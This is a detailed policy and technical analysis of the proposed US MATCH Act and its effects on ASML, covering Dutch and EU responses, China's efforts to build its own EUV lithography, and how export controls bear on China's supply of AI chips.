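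The bill could apply to any foreign machine with "more than zero percent" controlled US-origin content, compared with the 25 percent threshold that normally applies to China now. It could also apply to any machine containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, which covers practically every scanner.

The bill offers two ways to control such a machine. Washington could claim jurisdiction over the machine itself, or it could act through American parts by "restricting the end-uses of essential components" that US law already covers. With the second option, a component end-use control, Washington would not have to argue that the scanner itself was American.

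The original text would also require a licence to service equipment in the Chinese factories it covers, and Commerce would have to refuse every application. Servicing includes repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. The countrywide controls exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate.

The bill would change less for EUV than for immersion scanners, since the Netherlands already does not license EUV sales to China. But a future Dutch government would find it harder to start licensing those sales. If US officials concluded that an ally had materially weakened its controls, they would have 60 days to reimpose US controls.

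The original version alarmed equipment makers in the United States and abroad, as Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported, and Baumgartner soon replaced it. His new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time and drops the automatic refusal of servicing licences. It also lets Commerce remove the exemptions that suppliers in allied countries like the Netherlands now have under the EAR. It lists DUV light sources, which ASML makes in San Diego, among the components for officials to consider controlling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, with a further amendment, by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

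The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is a separate bill. Republican Pete Ricketts introduced it on 13 April with Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. It describes a diplomatic agreement encouraged by "positive incentives" as the best way to align controls. Before Washington could act alone, officials would have to certify for each country that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm US national security.

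| | House bill as introduced | House substitute, April 2026 | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| American content needed | More than zero, counting controlled parts only | More than zero, counting controlled parts only | More than zero, not limited to controlled parts |
| Servicing covered factories | Licence needed, always refused | Licence needed | Licence needed, always refused |
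| Expires | After five years | After five years | No expiry date |

The House substitute for the MATCH Act differs in substance from the Senate version, including in its test for American content. Read literally, the Senate's wording could cover a scanner because of a single ordinary American screw. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in a China and technology newsletter, calls the two chambers' versions identical in substance, which was roughly true in early April but no longer is.

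The servicing rule in the House substitute is also ambiguous. Freifeld reported that applications would no longer face a policy of denial, but the text also calls for officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", directly after a clause about presuming that export licences will be denied. This may be why Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that servicing licences would face the same presumption.

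### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is the text Baumgartner offered for the House's bill in June, and it includes the 240-day deadline. In July, senators planned to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in a package of changes to their own version, according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

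On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the MATCH Act, signalled support for adding a group of China chip bills to the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. IO+ reported on 8 December that Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington for two days of talks aimed at stopping the bill.

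A delay could force the sponsors to introduce the MATCH Act again, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Gallego still expected enough support for continued restrictions on chip technology for China. If the House substitute became law on 31 December 2026, the Netherlands would have until 28 August 2027 to comply, or until 27 October with the full extension.

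### The Dutch objection and the sponsors' answer

The Dutch government objects mainly to American law applying to Dutch exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma had raised the same objection with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in June (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has also said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

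The Dutch government also has a legal objection, since its neutral, case-by-case policy follows from EU rules. Export control under those rules "is not an export ban", according to the answers in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). The MATCH Act calls for countrywide controls under which officials normally refuse every application, but it also allows other policies with "the same practical effect". The legal difficulty is therefore smaller than the political one, because the Netherlands could meet that condition by considering each application and refusing it, much as it has kept EUV scanners out of China without a formal ban.

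The sponsors reply that the current arrangement is unfair. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Ricketts said that US restrictions are stricter than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". ChinaTalk gives the clearest example, which is servicing that only American toolmakers have had to stop. The Office of Senator Kim adds that foreign suppliers who follow looser rules undermine the purpose of the US restrictions.

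John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also appeals to ASML's self-interest. He told the Dutch newspaper Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market.

The fairness argument explains why Washington wants allies to adopt similar controls, but not why American officials should make decisions about Dutch machines if those allies refuse. The House substitute also supports the Dutch suspicion that Washington's motives are partly commercial, since it forbids extending the deadline if that would harm US companies' technology leadership relative to companies in allied countries.

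In practice, however, the principle matters less than the Dutch statements suggest. The Dutch government did not stop ASML from complying with the US zero threshold in 2023, and it ended the American claim by adopting its own licence rule.

The Trump administration has also tried cooperation. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of friendly countries that want to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. The Netherlands attended the founding meeting but did not sign the declaration there. The declaration is not a binding agreement on export controls, so it gives Washington no say over ASML's licences. The coalition could still provide some of the incentives the Senate bill mentions, such as joint investment or easier access to American technology.

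### What a complete cut-off would stop

The MATCH Act would not cut ASML off from all American parts, but American officials threatened something close to that in 2019 and would not need a new law to do it. A shipment from ASML's San Diego factory to its headquarters in Veldhoven is an export, even though it stays within the company. The Commerce Department could write to the exporter requiring a licence for every such shipment, then refuse to grant one. It sent letters of this kind in May 2025 to stop sales of chip-design software to China, and withdrew them in early July.

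If Commerce stopped all shipments from San Diego, ASML would run short of tin refill modules, and probably of nozzles and other droplet generator parts. It could finish some scanners with parts already in Veldhoven, unless Commerce restricted those too. After that, it could still assemble stages, mirrors and frames, but the machines would have no source of EUV light. The size of ASML's parts stock is not public, so it is unclear whether production could continue for weeks or for many months.

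The cut-off would also affect ASML's older machines, because the San Diego plant makes DUV light sources. ASML could buy these from the Japanese company Gigaphoton instead, but Gigaphoton probably could not replace all of the plant's output at once. If the Commerce Department also blocked parts from Wilton, ASML would lose the stages that move the masks in its EUV scanners.

TSMC, Samsung and Intel would keep using the scanners they already had, so chip production would not fall immediately. A shortage of new scanners would mainly limit their expansion. That would still hurt American AI companies, whose demand for processors and memory is one reason chipmakers are buying more EUV scanners.

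Running out of spare parts could cause trouble much sooner. In 2019 a droplet generator lasted about a month on average, so a factory with 20 scanners would have needed about 20 replacements a month. If the generators' ages were evenly spread and the factory had no spares, about half its scanners would have lost their light within 15 days of a cutoff. With 20 spares, it could have kept them all running for about a month. Current generators may last considerably longer. If they last three months, 20 spares would keep the scanners running for about three months.

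Customers would notice the loss gradually, because a wafer can take six months to become finished chips. Wafers past their last EUV layer could continue through the factory, while wafers that still needed EUV exposure would pile up. If factories had spare parts, an interruption of a few weeks might do little damage. An interruption of several months would leave a gap in the supply of the most advanced chips, and factories would need more time to recover after parts shipments resumed.

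Washington could try to punish ASML while sparing its customers. It could block parts for new scanners built in Veldhoven but allow spares to go directly from San Diego to TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Deliveries to Intel's factories in Oregon and Arizona would not be exports. But the machines also need German laser parts and mirrors, and ASML's Dutch managers run the EUV business. This arrangement would protect American chip supplies only as long as the Netherlands and Germany did not retaliate.

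A lasting cut-off would therefore damage an industry that Washington is trying to keep ahead of China's. It would also give ASML and its customers a strong reason to avoid American suppliers. A short halt is more plausible, because stocks would protect chipmakers for a while and the halt would show that the threat was serious.

### Restricting parts only for China

If Washington restricted only the parts that go into machines for China, ASML could keep supplying TSMC, Samsung and Intel. For EUV, this would cost almost nothing today because ASML sells no EUV machines to China. The restriction would only back up the Dutch policy.

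For immersion scanners, by contrast, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that people usually cite. China provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025. Most of the immediate cost would fall on ASML and its suppliers, and some on the San Diego operations that make light sources for these scanners.

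DUV light sources are also where American parts give Washington the most practical control, because ASML still sells DUV scanners to Chinese factories and the scanners already there need replacement parts. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is too vague to tell whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers to Chinese factories if ASML could no longer work on the machines. This uncertainty applies mainly to Gigaphoton, because Cymer's lasers from San Diego are already subject to the EAR and Commerce could require a licence for them without the Act.

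If the US restricted only the light sources made in San Diego, ASML might install sources from Japan's Gigaphoton in scanners for China. The bill could prevent this by extending US jurisdiction to the whole machine, or Washington could persuade Japan to adopt the same rule. Chinese suppliers are harder to control. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible maker of replacement light sources, and notes that unauthorised vendors already trade in parts for chipmaking tools.

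The servicing ban may also be less effective than some experts expect. They told ChinaTalk that the affected tools would stop working within a year, but many of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese citizens hired in China, and Chinese factories could employ them directly. They could still calibrate and repair a scanner but could not make its most specialised parts, so control over parts probably matters more than control over labour.

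### Could ASML stop using American parts?

ASML could reduce its exposure by making the San Diego parts in Europe. It has moved important work on the EUV source before, handing the design of the whole laser to Trumpf. The refill module and nozzle are much smaller than the laser, and ASML's Dutch company already owns most of the group's patents.

Even so, moving production could easily take years, especially if San Diego's specialists did not want to leave. ASML would have to build new equipment, train people and show that the new parts were as reliable as the old ones. A faulty nozzle can stop a scanner that costs well over $100 million, so chipmakers would want long tests before accepting a replacement.

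Washington could also make it harder for ASML to move production to Europe. Sending production drawings or software from California to Veldhoven is an export of technology, and the Commerce Department could require a licence for it. Parts made in Europe with American technology might still fall under a foreign direct product rule. Moving production would do more to protect ASML from a sudden loss of supplies than to free it from US law.

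Larger stocks of parts and a second production line are more practical. ASML could keep San Diego as its main factory while learning to make the most urgent parts elsewhere. Even if a European line supplied only spares for existing scanners, the threat of a cut-off would be much weaker, because factories in Taiwan and South Korea would keep running while governments negotiated.

### Could Europe retaliate?

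Europe's strongest response would also depend on parts that nobody else can supply, the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf. Germany could restrict Trumpf's shipments to the San Diego laboratory, or the supply of spare laser parts to Intel's American factories. Withholding mirrors and lasers from Veldhoven would put little pressure on the United States, since it would stop ASML's own production. The Netherlands could delay export licences for scanners and spare parts bound for the United States.

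Such measures could hurt American chipmaking within months. They would also hurt ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, and drive their best customers to look for other suppliers. EU export control law is meant for security risks, so a government would struggle to justify using it simply to retaliate.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, is better suited to the purpose. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The MATCH Act fits this description fairly well because it would threaten Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changed its licensing. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American services or investment, exclusion from public contracts, or export restrictions.

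The procedure is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then have about eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. The two steps together take about six months, longer than the 150 days in the Senate bill but shorter than the 240 in the House substitute. The EU must then negotiate before it retaliates. Since the instrument also covers threats, the Commission could start before the American deadline expired.

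Getting agreement may be harder than meeting the deadline. Countries with no chip equipment industry would have to risk a trade conflict to protect ASML's sales in China. In January 2026 some European leaders called for using the instrument when President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but he withdrew the threat before the EU acted. If the EU hesitated when a member state's territory was at stake, it might hesitate even more over sales of immersion scanners. The case for using the instrument would be much stronger if Washington cut off parts completely, because that would threaten Europe's most valuable technology company.

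The European Commission could also add the MATCH Act to the EU's 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists and lets them claim compensation for the damage those laws cause. But when the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran despite the statute, because they needed the American market more. ASML would face the same choice. Sjoerdsma told parliament that European law offered several ways to soften the effects of foreign legislation, but declined to speculate about using them.

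### China's penalties for companies that comply

ASML could also face punishment in China for obeying Washington. Under decrees that China issued in 2026, a foreign company that breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe penalties, according to IO+. One of them, described by Sjoerdsma, lets the Chinese government act against foreign laws it considers unlawful. China also plans a list of foreign organisations and people that help carry out such laws, and its countermeasures may apply outside China.

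ASML could face penalties whether or not it obeyed an American servicing ban. If it had promised to maintain a scanner in Shanghai and stopped because of the ban, the customer could claim breach of contract and the Chinese government could impose penalties. If it kept servicing the scanner, it could face American fines or lose access to American technology. A Dutch rule might not solve the problem, because China could treat it as help in carrying out an American policy.

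China could also restrict raw materials, and IO+ reports that observers expect it to. The dispute over Nexperia shows how quickly such retaliation can work. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. Washington had put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, so the 50 percent ownership rule of 29 September 2025 extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

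The next day the Dutch government took powers to block major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the loss of technology and production capacity. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave for the company to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

In early October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company packages most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries warned of shortages within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. The following month Washington suspended the ownership rule, China began to allow exports for civilian use, and the Dutch suspended their order.

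Nexperia's chips often cost only a few cents, yet a car factory could not do without them. A part's price is a poor guide to the damage its absence can do, and this applies to both a refill module in San Diego and the Chinese materials in ASML's supply chain. The Nexperia case also suggests that China may retaliate against the Netherlands even when the restriction came from Washington.

### Would xLight and Substrate add to American leverage?

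xLight, in California, is one of two American start-ups that want to change the technology. It is developing an EUV source based on a free-electron laser, which makes light by sending fast electrons through a row of magnets. The source would need no tin droplets, and although it would be large, one could supply several scanners at once. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight in return for a stake. The company hopes to have a working prototype by 2028.

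xLight wants to supply light to ASML's scanners, not to replace them. If chipmakers adopted its source, the light would come from a US-origin product in which the US government had a financial interest, and Washington could refuse to export it. That would be stronger control over the source than Washington has now, since today's source depends heavily on German parts.

Using xLight's free-electron laser would not necessarily bring ASML's scanner under US law. A chipmaker might buy the laser separately and install it in its own building, in which case the laser's value would probably not count towards the American content of a scanner shipped from Veldhoven. The scanner might contain less American content than before, because ASML could leave out the parts from San Diego. ASML and its customers could also limit their dependence on xLight by keeping tin-based sources as an alternative.

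Substrate, a San Francisco start-up that announced its plans in October 2025, aims to compete with ASML more directly. It is developing a lithography machine that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator, and it wants to make chips in its own American factories. It has raised more than $100 million and shown images of very fine printed patterns. But a chipmaker also needs to print them quickly, align them accurately over many layers and keep defects low. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography for many years in the last century, but it did not become the industry's standard method.

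If Substrate succeeded, the United States would depend less on ASML and could threaten the company with less harm to itself, although Substrate would not give Washington control over any part of ASML's machines. Neither start-up was close to succeeding in 2026, so neither makes a cut-off more believable now.

### When is the threat believable?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how governments can use economic networks to exert pressure. Such networks often depend on a few central hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can watch what passes through or shut an adversary out. Farrell and Newman call this exclusion the "chokepoint effect". One of their main examples is SWIFT, the banking message service from which the United States and Europe excluded Iranian banks.

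Excluding Iran from SWIFT worked partly because everyone else could keep using it. Restricting American parts in machines for China would likewise exclude China while the rest of the industry carried on. A complete cut-off would stop ASML from serving any of its customers, including American ones. The United States also shares control of the supply network with the Netherlands and Germany, whose parts are just as hard to replace. A threat to restrict parts for China is therefore much easier to believe than a threat to stop them all.

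But the threat could work even if the Dutch thought Washington was unlikely to carry it out, because they had little to gain by resisting. ASML sold 26 EUV scanners in 2019, and the dispute over SMIC concerned one. Financially, a 1-in-26 chance of losing a year's EUV sales, or about 4 percent, would have cancelled out the value of SMIC's order. The break-even chance was probably lower because ASML could sell the scanner to someone else, though possible future Chinese orders would have raised it.

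The threat that stopped the sale of one EUV scanner to China may not be convincing enough to stop all of ASML's sales there now. If ASML expects a fifth of its sales to come from China, giving them up for a year would cost it 20 percent of its revenue. Even if a cut-off would wipe out all its sales for that year, giving in would leave ASML better off financially only if it thought the chance of a cut-off was above 20 percent.

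The MATCH Act would make American action more likely by reducing the president's freedom to back down. If the allies had not complied by the deadline, Commerce would have to act, and American negotiators could tell the Dutch that the decision was not theirs. But officials would still have to write and enforce the rules, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do no more than the minimum.

The bill also gives the Dutch only a weak financial reason to comply. If they refused to tighten their controls, Washington would restrict ASML's sales to China anyway, so the company would lose much the same business. Refusing might even let the Dutch government tell China that the Americans were responsible. The main reason to comply would be to keep licensing decisions in The Hague, as with the older immersion scanners in 2024.

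An earlier American attempt to control European exports failed. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies on their territory to continue, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk points out that the 1982 order came with little consultation, while the MATCH Act follows years of negotiation. It also argues that European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas ASML's Chinese sales are mainly a commercial interest.

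A Dutch minister could order ASML to deliver a scanner, as European governments ordered companies to resume work on the pipeline. But the minister could not order the American factory in San Diego to send a new droplet generator if the scanner needed one.

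## Has EUV been kept out of China?

No public evidence shows that a complete ASML EUV scanner has reached China. Some EUV parts probably have, and so has a good deal of knowledge, because former ASML engineers have helped China build its own prototype. By August 2026, the prototype hadn't produced a working chip. Many outside experts think China won't build a scanner that a factory could use until the mid-2030s or later.

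### Lutnick's allegation

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML executives that an EUV scanner could be operating in China. He raised this in several meetings, and ASML denied it outright, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026).

After a meeting in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". It counts 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China, according to the technology news site TechSpot. These are all 340 that ASML has built.

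ASML also argues that nobody could move a scanner without its knowledge. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes, customers need ASML's help to relocate it, and ASML monitors its machines online and would notice if one lost its connection. This is convincing for the 314 machines in use but less so for the other 26, because a switched-off machine presumably sends no data, and someone could have sold its parts separately. A Chinese factory would struggle to keep a smuggled scanner running without ASML's spare parts, though engineers could still learn a lot by taking it apart.

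US officials have published no evidence, and the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that people briefed on the information called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded", and that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China.

Senior officials, speaking anonymously, made a narrower, more believable claim. They said ASML had shipped Chinese customers specialised transport equipment and other components for use with EUV scanners, but they would not supply records. ASML replied that it had never shipped China anything "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

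The officials and ASML could both be telling the truth. The American definition of "specially designed" leaves out some parts that also fit other equipment, so they may be describing the same shipments differently. ASML's denial also covers only its own shipments. The Economist reports that some experts believe components could have gone through ASML's suppliers or other third parties.

If Washington had strong evidence, it could probably act on it, because anyone who sent American-made parts to China without a required licence could face a penalty, as Applied Materials did. The officials would not explain why they had brought no public case. The simpler explanation is that their evidence is weak, though they may be protecting an intelligence source. DutchNews notes that the US had aired similar suspicions before, also without evidence.

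The Dutch government defended its controls but did not open an investigation. In late June trade minister Sjoerdsma went to Washington to persuade Lutnick and members of Congress that the Netherlands strictly enforces its controls. During his visit the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led AI supply-chain coalition. An internal foreign ministry note of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), described the Bloomberg article as sharing "geruchten" (rumours). A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the authorities saw no reason for enforcement action at that time. He would not say whether Washington had shared any information. Neither government appears to have published anything since that settles the matter.

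### The prototype in Shenzhen

China's own EUV project is a more serious challenge to the embargo. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in early 2025 in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory. The machine nearly fills a factory floor. The engineers first tried to match the size of ASML's scanner, but failed and made theirs many times larger to get more power.

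The prototype generates EUV light, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that it had not produced any chips. The Chinese government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

Most of this account comes from two anonymous people, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. But patent filings and recruitment advertisements support parts of it. An optics institute in Changchun, for example, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers.

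The two people said that copying ASML's technology would have been nearly impossible without its former staff. Many of them were recently retired, Chinese-born engineers who worked under false names inside the laboratory. A national recruitment drive for chip experts offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters calls him ASML's former head of light source technology. Asia Times describes a post that sounds more junior, as a scientist at ASML Research from 2015 until he left the Netherlands in 2021. He worked in the Netherlands in either role, so restrictions on parts from San Diego could not have kept his knowledge out of China.

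Export licences do little to control the knowledge engineers carry with them. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but the company has trouble enforcing them across borders, and European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees. One China watcher blamed the Dutch authorities for a "massive security failure", according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The Dutch government is preparing rules that would make research institutions screen their staff, but these would not prevent retired ASML engineers from taking jobs in Shenzhen.

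The project also needs foreign parts. Its engineers salvage components from older ASML machines and buy others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. They also use restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from both DUV and EUV machines. If this is right, some EUV parts are already in China, but that does not show that ASML sent them or that China has a complete scanner.

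### How far behind is China's light source?

The Shenzhen prototype's power is not public. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, showed another Chinese EUV light source at an industry fair in October 2026. Staff at the stand said that 90 percent of it was Chinese-made and that mass production was three to five years away, according to *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*, a report by the Shanghai news site 上观新闻.

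Langdao's website lists a model with a 1,000-watt laser and an output above 15 watts. EconoTimes could not confirm that this was the model on display (*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*). ASML's recent production machines have 600-watt sources, 40 times the 15-watt figure.

The real gap is probably larger, because ASML's figures are for light that reaches the scanner, while Langdao does not state where it measured its 15 watts. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives a conversion efficiency of over 2 percent, so the source's 1,000-watt laser should produce more than 20 watts of usable EUV light at the plasma. For a scanner to receive 15 watts, up to three-quarters of that light would have to reach it.

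The proportion was much lower in ASML's machines. In 2019, 21.5 kilowatts of laser light at an efficiency of about 5.5 percent would have produced roughly 1,180 watts of EUV light at the plasma, of which 250 watts, or about a fifth, reached the scanner. At that rate, Langdao's source would deliver only about 4 watts, roughly 1/140 of what ASML's customers get. This estimate is rough because both of Langdao's figures are minimums, but it suggests that the company measured its 15 watts close to the plasma.

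Even 15 watts at the scanner would be too little for mass production. ASML's 250-watt source supported 125 wafers an hour in 2018. At the same ratio, 15 watts would support 7.5 wafers an hour, or slightly more because some of each wafer's time in the scanner is spent on loading and positioning. If a chip needed, for illustration, 20 EUV layers, a scanner running day and night would complete the EUV work on about nine wafers a day.

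More power requires a much stronger laser that still hits each droplet accurately. It also produces more heat and more tin to keep off the collector. ASML needed about seven years to go from 250 watts in production to demonstrating 1,000. Langdao is developing a stronger model, which it says is past the proof-of-principle stage. The secret project in Shenzhen may also have a better source than Langdao's, which 上观新闻 ranks first only among those shown in public.

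Other Chinese groups are trying different methods. A team in Harbin makes the plasma with an electric discharge, according to TrendForce (2025). TechInsights' *China's EUV “DeepSeek Moment”* compares this source to Western technology from 15 years ago, with a twentieth of the power. Only one scanner with such a source was ever delivered, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011, and ASML chose the laser method because it gave more light. Lumiverse, a company in Hefei, has a desktop-sized source for making 14-nanometre chips, according to a South China Morning Post article reproduced in Chen's *Hefei-based Lumiverse reveals current status of EUV technology in China* (2025). Chipmakers can already make such chips with DUV scanners.

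### From a light source to a usable scanner

A chip factory needs a source that runs reliably for months. Langdao lists more than 100 hours of continuous operation, or about four days, whereas ASML's droplet generators averaged more than 700 hours in 2019. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems Langdao still faces.

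The source also has to deliver a steady dose, which is the amount of light that each spot on the wafer receives. Too much or too little makes the printed lines the wrong width. HardverFokusz.hu gives the stability of Langdao's plasma as 3 percent, which could be good or bad depending on how the brightness varies. If it varies randomly from pulse to pulse, averaging over 1,000 pulses would shrink the variation to 3/√1,000, or about 0.1 percent. If it drifts slowly by 3 percent, averaging does not help, and the scanner has to correct for the drift.

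The optics may be even harder. The best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so ten in a row pass on 0.7^10, or less than 3 percent. Ten mirrors that each reflected 65 percent would pass on less than half as much, so poor mirrors can cancel out a doubling of the source's power. Small errors in the mirrors' shape also blur the pattern.

The people who spoke to Reuters said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team could not get optics like those from Zeiss. The Changchun institute made the prototype operational by feeding EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement.

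A scanner must also move the mask and wafer at high speed and line up each layer with the last. China's experience with DUV suggests this part is difficult too. DUV scanners need neither tin plasma nor a vacuum, yet James reports that Chinese lithography production is stuck at five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

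### When could China have one?

Forecasts differ partly because some are about a prototype that prints a few working chips, while others are about a machine that a factory can run at a reasonable cost, which is much harder to build.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive | April 2025 | China needs "many, many years" to develop EUV |
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
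| People close to the project, according to Reuters | December 2025 | 2030 is more realistic |
| Most industry experts, according to The Economist | July 2026 | Could be a decade before a fully functional machine |
| Langdao staff, according to 上观新闻 | October 2026 | Mass production of the light source in three to five years |
| Korean experts, according to Jo | October 2026 | Doubtful that China can build a viable machine within a decade |

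Several of these people have a stake in the answer. Langdao needs investors, and Fouquet's shareholders would like to hear that ASML will have no competitor for a long time. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity helps them attract money. Ahn thinks China may also want to convince Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

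The most optimistic public predictions have been inaccurate so far. In early 2025, TrendForce relayed reports that a Chinese EUV machine would enter trial production that year and full manufacturing in 2026. The August description of a prototype that had not produced chips suggests that this schedule has slipped.

ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long China might take to make commercial chips with EUV. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and its customers began selling chips made with EUV in 2019. If China took as long after its 2025 prototype, it would have commercial chips in 2043. At twice ASML's pace, it would have them in 2034. China should be faster than ASML was, because its engineers know that the technology works and have ASML's design to copy. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that there was "no doubt" it was technically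 feasible and that the only question was when.

The insiders and the sceptics could both be right, because China could print test chips around 2030 and still lack a scanner suitable for mass production until the mid-2030s. The Chinese government might accept a slow, unreliable machine that no commercial customer would buy, which would bring that date forward, but money alone cannot make up for mirrors that do not form a sharp enough image.

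### Did the embargo speed up China's effort?

Critics of the embargo argue that it pushed China to build the machines it could no longer buy, and the timing supports them. Asia Times reports that Beijing began putting substantial resources into lithography after the US moved to block EUV sales in 2019. The recruitment drive also began in 2019, and ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

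Washington also put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, before ASML's licence expired. Huawei now coordinates much of the EUV project. It would have had a strong reason to seek its own supply of chips even if SMIC had received the scanner, so the EUV embargo cannot fully explain the change.

The US Commerce Department has pointed out that China's ambitions also predate the embargo. In 2018 an American court found that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets, so attempts to acquire the company's technology had begun before the licence expired. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *厚度决定速度* ("Thickness determines speed") attributes Langdao's quick progress to a long build-up rather than sudden genius. Langdao grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

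Most likely, China already wanted its own machines, and American pressure on EUV and Huawei made the work more urgent and better funded. Selling scanners to China would not necessarily have ended the effort, and it would have given Chinese engineers complete machines to study and years of practice using them.

Any acceleration must be weighed against the time China has lost. SMIC expected to have its scanner installed by mid-2020. Even if the Shenzhen prototype makes chips in 2028, China will have gone eight years without one. The people involved in the project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. One of them said China wanted the US "100% kicked out" of its supply chains. The embargo's main drawback would come later, if China succeeded, because a fully Chinese scanner would need neither a Dutch export licence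 nor spare parts from San Diego.

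## How far does the EUV block limit China's supply of AI chips?

In 2026, China's lack of EUV scanners explains only a modest part of its shortage of AI chips. SMIC's transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's and many of its chips are faulty, but a shortage of fast memory limits Huawei's output more. Chinese companies have also bought, smuggled and rented processors made abroad, which requires no EUV scanner in China. The EUV restriction will probably matter more by 2028, when China should be making much more of its own memory.

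### How SMIC prints fine features without EUV

An immersion scanner can print features as small as about 36 nanometres in one exposure, so its closest lines repeat about every 72 nanometres (one line and one gap). The densest wiring on a 7-nanometre-class chip repeats about every 40 nanometres, which is too close to print in one exposure. "7 nanometres" is the name of a chip generation and doesn't measure any part of the chip.

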